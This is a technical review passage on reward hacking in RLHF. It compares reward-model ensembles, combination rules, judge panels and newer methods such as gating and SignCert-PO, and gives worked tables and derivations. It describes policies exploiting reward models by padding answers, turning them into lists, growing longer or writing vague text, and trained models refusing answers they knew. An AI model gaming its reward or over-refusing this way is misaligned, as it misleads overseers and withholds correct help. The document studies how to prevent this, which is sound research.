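Worst-case combination takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted combination subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a chosen $\lambda$, so it penalises responses on which the models disagree. The following example uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and three responses, of which the second is the best:

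| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fools no model | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools every model | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the response that exploits one reward model higher than the best response, but the other two rules don't. All three rules rank the response that exploits every reward model first.

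Coste and colleagues first tested the ensembles without training the policy, by sampling up to 12,500 responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Ensembles of models with 44 million parameters raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with the average single model. When they flipped 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement between human annotators, the gain was about 75%. With these noisy labels, the mean led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules didn't.

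In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, compared with about 20% under uncertainty weighting. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that only some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little.

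These results are encouraging, but they measure quality only by the gold model's scores. If the gold model gives longer answers higher scores, a policy that pads its answers will seem to improve. The labels were also flipped at random, whereas human annotators might favour particular kinds of response.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found more hacking. They also asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

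The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their differences became clear under optimisation. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Other models with its pretraining seed scored the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored them 2.35. Two models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time otherwise.

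An ensemble should therefore gain more from different pretraining seeds than from different fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models with 3 billion parameters each.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
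| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

At this size, taking the mean of the reward models' scores did slightly better than taking the lowest score, taking the median, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. The cautious rules had a small advantage only with the smallest reward models for summaries.

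Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The next table shows the larger reward model's scores for summaries at two KL penalty weights.

| Size of each reward model | KL weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
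| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Loosening the penalty made the summaries worse in every case with the smallest reward models, but they worsened least with five pretraining seeds. With the medium reward models, the summaries kept improving only when the ensemble used different pretraining seeds.

One larger model can be better than several small ones. The five smallest models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, yet they did far worse than a single model with 770 million. But at the lower KL weight, five models with 770 million parameters each did better than a single model with 3 billion, scoring 2.04 against 1.73.

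The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also judged the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons. Ensembles did better in this evaluation too, but it showed more reward hacking in the PPO runs.

### Hacks that fooled every model

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training on an ensemble had failed to prevent:

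- The assistant's answers turned into lists. About half of them were lists after training, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

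In the news task, ensembles barely helped, and it made little difference which seeds varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

They attribute the surviving hacks to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data. If the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, none of the combination rules can correct the error.

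### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps when models share some of their errors. Suppose $J$ judges score responses on a common scale, and each judge's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

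The numerator adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances. With independent errors, the result would be $\sigma^2/J$, so the panel is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67. More judges soon stop helping, because the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$:

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | Limit |
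| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The correlation here is between the judges' errors, not their scores. Signals with correlated scores push the combined ranking in the same direction. Two accurate judges have highly correlated scores because both are usually right.

Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, which found that nine leading language models from seven families provided only about two effective votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't ensure that their mistakes are independent.

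### How search finds the remaining errors

A small average error can still cause trouble, because optimisation looks for the responses with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab study the simplest case, where a program samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance $v$. The selected response's score then overstates its quality by an expected amount of at most

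$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where $\bar b$ is any constant that the judges add to every response to the prompt. The constant doesn't affect which response wins.

To derive the second term, let $z_k$ be the mean error on response $k$. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, and for any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \le \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

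The first step replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all of them, and the second uses the assumption about extreme errors. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the square root.

The table compares this limit for one judge with $\sigma = 1$ and for five such judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5:

| Responses searched | One judge | Five judges |
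| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.04 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.23 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.88 |

With five judges, the developer can search 1,024 responses under the same limit on overstatement that applies to one judge at 64. The limit still keeps rising as the developer searches more responses.

The selected response can also be worse than the best one in the sample, but the expected loss of quality is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. Both limits are conservative. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

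The limits still hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and extreme errors stay as rare as assumed. But Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can violate these assumptions by moving the policy towards responses that the judges score inaccurately.

### Why agreement doesn't rule out error

Developers might hope to spot exploitation by checking whether the judges disagree. To test this idea, split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. The variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance between the judges' scores, are

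$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u_j)$$

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. For example, consider two panels of five judges:

| Variance of the shared error | Variance of each judge's own error | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

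The second panel disagrees ten times as much, but its mean has only a fifth of the error variance.

No other statistic calculated from the scores can solve this problem. Suppose all five judges give flattering answers two more points than they deserve. Their scores would be the same if flattering answers really were two points better and the judges scored them correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

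If the outside measure is another learned judge, and its errors are independent of the panel's with variance $\tau^2$, the panel's shared error appears larger than it is by $\tau^2$. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, an outside judge with noise variance 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Comparing the panel with two outside judges whose errors were independent of each other brought the estimate back to 0.62.

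An outside judge that makes the same mistakes as the panel will hide those mistakes. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found less hacking when the larger reward model was the judge than when PaLM 2 was.

Disagreement between reward models can still help against errors that only some of them make, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Afrin and Shihab tried using disagreement to choose which prompts to train on. Across three pairs of training runs, a separate judge's average score was 0.023 higher than with random selection, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

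### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis on five open-source reward models from three families: three DeBERTa models, a Gemma model and a Mistral model. In the first audit, each panel picked the best of 32 responses from a small language model, and a separate Llama reward model stood in for true quality. The table shows results for responses from two language models, SmolLM2 and Qwen:

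| Panel | Effective number of judges | Overstatement, SmolLM2 | Overstatement, Qwen | Quality lost, SmolLM2 | Quality lost, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One DeBERTa | 1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Two DeBERTas | 1.13–1.16 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.72 | 1.44 |
| Four models, three families | 1.49–1.56 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.45 |

Four models were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. They reduced the overstatement in scores by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore give less inflated scores without becoming much better at finding good responses.

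The audit tested only one panel of four, so the improvement might come from the particular models added rather than from their number. Noise in the Llama model would also make the panel's errors look more correlated than they are, so the true effective number may be higher than 1.5.

A second audit fixed both problems by testing all 31 possible panels on mathematics problems with known answers. Across 120 test problems, panels of all five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overstated quality less.

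With 32 responses per problem, the mean of all five reward models picked a correct response for 10.0% of the problems. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted combination both reached 10.8%, and the best single model, chosen on separate data, reached 7.5%. None of these differed reliably from the mean. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%, so every combination missed the correct responses for most of the problems that had one. Only about 3% of the language model's responses were correct, and the results might differ for a stronger model.

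Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that developers could calculate from their own data. When calculated from 80 problems, it never gave a limit tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

### A panel of judges in GRPO training

A GRPO experiment shows how a shared error can spread during training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

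At their default settings, the judges accepted too many wrong answers for the models to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made them stricter, until each accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. But the stricter judges also rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve about former-state capitals that Llama answered correctly, and a Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, although none of these questions appeared in training.

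A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, did not solve the problem. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Although the judges came from different developers, they tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, 76% to 88% of the correct answers that each judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

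A vote could remove errors specific to one judge, but in this experiment those errors did little damage outside the training questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The shared doubt, however, spread to a whole category.

Training also amplified the doubt. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 95% of those it had refused, so it could still produce most of the answers.

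Giving the judge the reference answer helped more than adding judges. When the Qwen judge was given the reference answer, neither trained model refused to name any former-state capital it had known. On new factual questions from PopQA, Llama scored 85.9 out of 100 with this judge, compared with 69.0 with the strict judge without the reference and 81.7 with the lenient one. The experiment covers only short factual answers and accept-or-reject verdicts, so averaging scores for longer responses might give different results.

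### Caution, cost and alternatives to ensembles

Too much caution can also hold a policy back. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a form of worst-case training that assumes the least favourable rewards within a set distance of a single reward model's scores. The policy's best gold score was 0.79, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO. Their own method reached 1.43 by minimising the gap between the policy and the best possible policy under the same assumed rewards. They explain that it hedges according to the reward model's ranking of the responses, which ordinary worst-case training can ignore.

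An ensemble of five also needs five training runs, and all five models have to score every response the policy generates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer computing resources because it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters for each member. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members that share a pretrained model are likely to share more errors.

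Other researchers try to get the benefit of several reward models from a single one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how uncertain each score is and gives responses with uncertain scores less influence when GRPO standardises the group's rewards. However, if people's labels favour long answers, a model trained on them could overrate long answers while its estimated uncertainty stays low.

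*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several copies of part of a reward model's network together, then merges them into one. In PPO training with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better merged models generally earned higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models trained with different seeds. But the reward models were weak. On helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, the ensembles agreed with people about 55% of the time and the best merged model 57.6%.

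### Outliers and shared errors in ranks

Because ranking caps each signal's influence, it limits the damage from one faulty model even when the developer simply averages the ranks. The three responses from the start of the section would get these averages and GRPO advantages:

| Response | Average score | Advantage, scores | Average rank | Advantage, ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fools one model | 2 | −0.27 | −0.6 | −1.02 |
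| Fools no model | 1.5 | −1.07 | −0.2 | −0.34 |
| Fools every model | 3 | +1.34 | +0.8 | +1.36 |

Ranking moves the best response above the one that fools a single model, but the response that fools every model gets the only positive advantage with or without ranking.

The cautious rules are also easier to apply to ranks, because the models' arbitrary constants no longer affect which score is lowest, and $\lambda$ doesn't need adjusting when the scale of the scores changes.

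The variance formula also applies to ranks if a model's error on a response is defined as the difference between the rank it gives and the rank under the true objective. If five models' rank errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ranks still reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent models would.

Ranking can even increase the influence of a shared error, because it turns small score differences into full steps in rank. If eight answers are almost equally good and all five models score lists slightly higher, the answers written as lists take the top ranks under every model.

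## Which combination rules reduce the risk?

When several reward models are averaged, a policy can still raise its total reward by improving on an easy signal instead of a hard one. Several 2026 papers propose combination rules to address this and other failures of weighted mixtures, but many of them need more information than ranks contain.

### Crediting the easy signal only after the hard one

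Li and colleagues propose a gate, which gives credit for an auxiliary signal such as brevity only if the response also satisfies a trusted signal, the anchor. They call the method Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where the $R_k$ are the auxiliary signals and each $\lambda_k$ sets the size of a bonus. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only auxiliary signal and $\lambda = 1$, the gate changes just one of the four possible rewards:

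| Response | Equal-weight average | Gated reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

If every answer in a group is wrong, all the gated rewards are zero and GRPO makes no update, whereas a weighted sum would still reinforce the short answers.

On Qwen3-4B with the brevity signal, the gated model solved 58.1% of held-out problems in four attempts (a pass@4 of 0.581), compared with 22.0% for the equal-weight sum. The table shows the same measure for all eight combinations of model and auxiliary signal:

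| Auxiliary signal and model | Equal-weight sum | Gated | Correctness only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity, 1.7B | 13.8% | 45.3% | 48.1% |
| Brevity, 4B | 22.0% | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| Negative answer, 1.7B | 2.6% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| Negative answer, 4B | 4.1% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Under 60 ms, 1.7B | 9.6% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Under 60 ms, 4B | 35.0% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| Under 3 ms, 1.7B | 0.0% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
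| Under 3 ms, 4B | 10.8% | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The gated models also kept some of the auxiliary benefit. Mathematical solutions were 33% and 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and programs from models trained with the 60-millisecond signal ran 11% to 14% faster. The size of the bonus had little effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model with the brevity bonus, accuracy per attempt stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

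Rewarding brevity still reduced accuracy even with the gate, especially for the Llama models, which were 11 and 14 percentage points less accurate than with correctness alone. The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, but the models still wrote many of them. Such answers made up 39% of the 1.7B Qwen model's responses after gated training, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. A model that learns to be brief on problems it can solve seems to become brief on the others too.

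### Choosing the anchor

In mathematics, correctness is the obvious anchor. When the choice is less clear, Li and colleagues train the starting policy on each signal alone for 300 steps and measure how far it moves. They choose the signal that moves it least as the anchor, then discard these trial policies and start again with the gated reward.

The rule measures how far the policy moves as a KL divergence per token, using text from the trial policy. The idea is that a shortcut is usually something the starting policy almost never writes. If training turns a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 into the only response, the divergence for the whole response is ln 1,000, or 6.9. The rule chose correctness every time, because the policy moved 2.8 to 23 times as far when trained on an auxiliary signal as when trained on correctness.

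The choice of anchor can depend on the direction of the comparison. Measuring the divergence on the starting policy's text would have made brevity the anchor for the 4B model, with a score of 0.15 against 0.68 for correctness. That text hardly ever contains the new shortcut, so a divergence measured on it can't capture how unusual the shortcut is.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't show that a signal is trustworthy. A signal that gives every response in a group the same score would never move the policy, so it would be selected despite being useless. A signal could also be selected because it rewards a bad habit that the starting policy already has, such as flattery. And a hard signal may move the policy little because the policy learns it slowly. In programming, 64% of the untrained 1.7B model's programs already finished within 3 milliseconds, far more than were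 correct, yet the policy still moved less when trained on correctness.

### When the anchor is a learned score

Every anchor in these experiments was a pass/fail check of correctness. A learned reward model has no pass mark, and putting its raw score into the formula weakens the gate. Suppose the anchor scores a good long answer 0.7 and a worse short one 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the long answer drops to 0.35 and the short one stays at 0.4, so the worse answer wins, as it would against any long answer that scores less than twice as high.

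Negative anchor scores are worse because the gate then penalises brevity. A response that the anchor scores −2 gets a reward of −2 if it is short and −1 if it is long. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the anchor's scores arbitrary, so adding a constant to them could reverse the incentive.

A developer could set a pass mark by checking which scores correspond to answers that people accept. The gate would then stop the policy from exploiting auxiliary signals at the anchor's expense, but it wouldn't stop the policy from exploiting the anchor. It would also give a flawed anchor more influence over the reward. With one auxiliary signal and $\lambda = 1$, a response that exploits the anchor's flaws keeps at least half the maximum reward, even if the auxiliary signal gives it zero.

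### Rewards that level off

Some signals matter only up to a point. Once an answer is safe enough, further gains in its safety score are worth little, but a plain sum gives them the same weight as earlier gains.

Economists describe diminishing returns with the Inada conditions, under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and later ones add almost nothing. An Inada-inspired transformation applies this pattern to a reward signal, so raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one.

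The log-sigmoid transformation is a milder version. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace each score with the logarithm of the chance that the response beats a reference answer. In their example, two responses have the same total raw score, but the transformed scores add up to −0.21 for the response that does well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and to −0.81 for the uneven one. The transformed score can't rise above zero, which also limits what a response can gain by fooling one reward model.

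The transformation does not help with pass/fail signals, because a signal with two values still has two values afterwards. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen models with the log-sigmoid rule. The models collapsed just as they did with the plain sum, and their final accuracies were within one percentage point of those reached with the plain sum.

Ranking or standardising the transformed scores can also undo the levelling. Suppose four responses have safety scores of 5 to 8 relative to the reference, so that all of them are almost certain to beat it:

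| Score | Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid, standardised | Log-sigmoid, ranked | Capped at 5, then ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.0067 | −1.64 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.0025 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.0009 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |

In a raw sum, these differences would be negligible. Standardising within the group magnifies them again. With ranking, the transformation has no effect because it preserves the order. A hard cap works better with ranks because it turns every score above the limit into a tie. Tied responses share a rank, so safety stops influencing a group once every response in it is safe enough.

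### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

The rules so far take the scores as given. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ignore scores on which two judges disagree strongly. Each judge reads the same list of criteria and gives a response a score on a scale with $L$ points. The disagreement is

$$d = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{L - 1}$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the training program replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in the group, which makes its advantage zero. With a threshold of 0.3 and scores from 1 to 10, this happens when the judges are at least three points apart:

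| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Advantage, averaging | Advantage, dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9 | 8 | +1.13 | +1.41 |
| b | 6 | 6 | −0.20 | 0 |
| c | 10 | 5 | +0.60 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 4 | −1.53 | −1.41 |

Averaging reinforces response c, although judge B considers it worse than b. Dropping it leaves its probability alone.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges. Averaging the judges gave a score of 0.307 on the HealthBench benchmark, below the 0.339 for the best single judge. Dropping about 5% of responses raised the score to 0.347. That is a large improvement over averaging for such a small change, but the score is only 0.008 above that of the best single judge. They also tried several thresholds and report the best one.

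They reached 0.364 by also giving more weight to the judge that was more certain of its score, meaning that it put most of its probability on a single number. Without dropping, these weights gave only 0.330.

Dropping responses on which judges disagree makes sense only if the judges measure the same quality. A helpfulness model and a safety classifier should disagree about clear instructions for making a poison, and dropping that response would remove a case in which the weights are supposed to determine the reward. The rule also misses errors that both judges share.

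### Discounting fragile advantages

A developer with only one reward model can check how easily its evaluation would change, even though there is no disagreement between models to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this for the sign of the advantage.

Most reward models summarise a response as a list of numbers $h$ and calculate the score as a weighted sum of them. With $\bar h$ for the group's average and $A_j$ for a response's score minus the group mean, the smallest change in those weights that could reduce the advantage to zero has length

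$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

This follows because the advantage is the product of the weights and $h_j - \bar h$, so changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes the advantage by at most $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The method, SignCert-PO, assumes the least favourable change of that size and multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$.

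Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their distances from the group's average are 2 and 10. Their values of $\Delta$ are then 0.25 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3, while the second becomes −0.5. The method thus reverses the sign of a fragile response's advantage instead of setting it to zero. In the Pythia experiment below, the value of $\epsilon$ used reversed the sign for 40% of the responses in each batch.

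A larger gold model compared the trained policies' responses with reference responses written by people. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response:

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
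| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where Dr. GRPO did badly. On Qwen 1.5B summaries it made no clear difference, and a method that also changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The ensemble used smaller reward models than the other methods to keep its total size comparable, but larger ones didn't improve its result on the Pythia summaries.

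The method doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the method. The method also can't correct a reward model's error if the error persists under small changes to the weights, because such an error has a large $\Delta$.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on a reference policy's responses. They train a policy to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption.

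Standardise both rewards over the reference policy's responses. Any true reward that fits can then be split into $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If $g$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, the first part contributes $rg$. In the worst case, the unknown part penalises every other change in the policy, which leaves a guaranteed improvement of

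$$r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the squared relative change in a response's probability, averaged over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting $g^2$ removes the movement needed to gain the proxy reward, so the penalty applies only to the remaining movement.

With $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, a correlation of $r = 0.9$ guarantees an improvement of 0.46, but with $r = 0.4$ the same policy could be 0.52 worse than the reference. Developers can't observe $r$ without the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of $r$ and chose the one with the best worst-case result, using 0.4 for language models. But changing $r$ also changes which rewards count as plausible, so this procedure doesn't measure the actual correlation.

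The language-model test of the method used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. The method had a better worst-case reward than an ensemble, whose true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's. This comparison favours the method because it optimises worst-case reward. The guarantee covers only responses that the reference policy could have generated, because the correlation places no limit on the reward for other responses.

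A second version is closer to choosing weights for a mixture. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and trains the policy for the worst weights that fit the correlation. The developer can also see from the result which weights would hurt the policy most. In traffic and pandemic simulations, this version did well under the worst weights for the known features, but less well when the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng didn't test it on language models.

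### Separate policies for conflicting signals

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that conflicting signals shouldn't be combined into one advantage. Its method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each signal and one negative policy that learns to produce responses failing on at least one signal. The policies all share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix.

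To choose each token, the program combines the policies' logits, which are the scores a language model turns into next-token probabilities:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

With two signals, a developer might choose weights of 0.8 and 0.7 and subtract half the negative policy's logits. The developer can change these weights later without new training. PRISM generates its training responses from the combined policy, unlike methods that average the parameters of separately trained models.

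On two sets of science questions, the signals were correctness and the required format. The table shows the share of answers that satisfied both on GPQA, the harder set:

| Model | GRPO, summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3% | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

Most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from format. The share of correctly formatted answers rose to 81%, compared with 26% for GDPO, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. Liang and colleagues also report an 8.0-point lead in overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that figure seems to contain an averaging error. PRISM's three GPQA scores for that model average 47.6, not the reported 58.5, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

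Memory and computation grow with the number of policies, even after training, because every policy has to process every token. The signals also still conflict, so a developer has to choose how much helpfulness to give up for safety. A policy trained on a flawed signal can still learn to exploit it, but the developer can reduce that policy's weight without retraining.

### Which rules work with ranks?

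Ranks show which response is better but not whether any response is good enough. Rules that depend on a minimum standard therefore need the original scores in at least one step.

| Rule | What it needs | Use with ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gating | A pass mark for the anchor | Rank the auxiliary signals, but not the anchor |
| Smooth levelling-off | A reference level and a scale that doesn't depend on the group | No effect if applied before ranking |
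| Hard cap | A level that counts as good enough | Cap first, then rank with shared ranks for ties |
| Dropping on disagreement | A common scale for the judges | Possible, but near-ties cause many false alarms |
| SignCert-PO | Score gaps and the reward model's internal features | Would need a version for pairs of responses |
| Correlated proxies | An average reward that can rise during training | Only with ranks against fixed reference responses |
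| Separate policies | One advantage per signal | Possible without changing the rule |

Jia and colleagues' reward for image questions already combines a gate with ranks, because only correct answers get a bonus for their rank.

Disagreement between judges is harder to interpret when it is measured in ranks. If eight responses are equally good, two judges may order them at random. A response's two ranks would then be at least three places apart 47% of the time, so a disagreement threshold of 0.3 would discard nearly half the group over trivial differences.

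The correlated-proxies rule fails with ordinary group ranks. They average zero for every policy, so $g$ would stay at zero and the best strategy would be to leave the policy unchanged. Ranking each response against a fixed set of reference responses would avoid this, because the average could then rise as the policy improved.

### Checks during training

Developers should log each signal's original scores separately, because a combined score can rise even when the model collapses. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the 4B model and the brevity signal, training on the equal-weight sum raised the average of the two signals on held-out problems from 0.03 to 0.60, but the model collapsed and its accuracy was 21%. Training on correctness alone produced an accuracy of 50%, yet the average reached only 0.35. When signals are combined by rank, the total averages zero at every step, so logging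 it would be even less informative.

The log should include response length and some complete responses. When Li and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on hard problems with the equal-weight sum, its typical response was only eight tokens long. This would be easy to miss from its accuracy, which was 17.2%, compared with 20.1% for training on correctness alone. Length can also grow unnoticed. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' experiments, training against one judge raised the share of responses that hit a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%.

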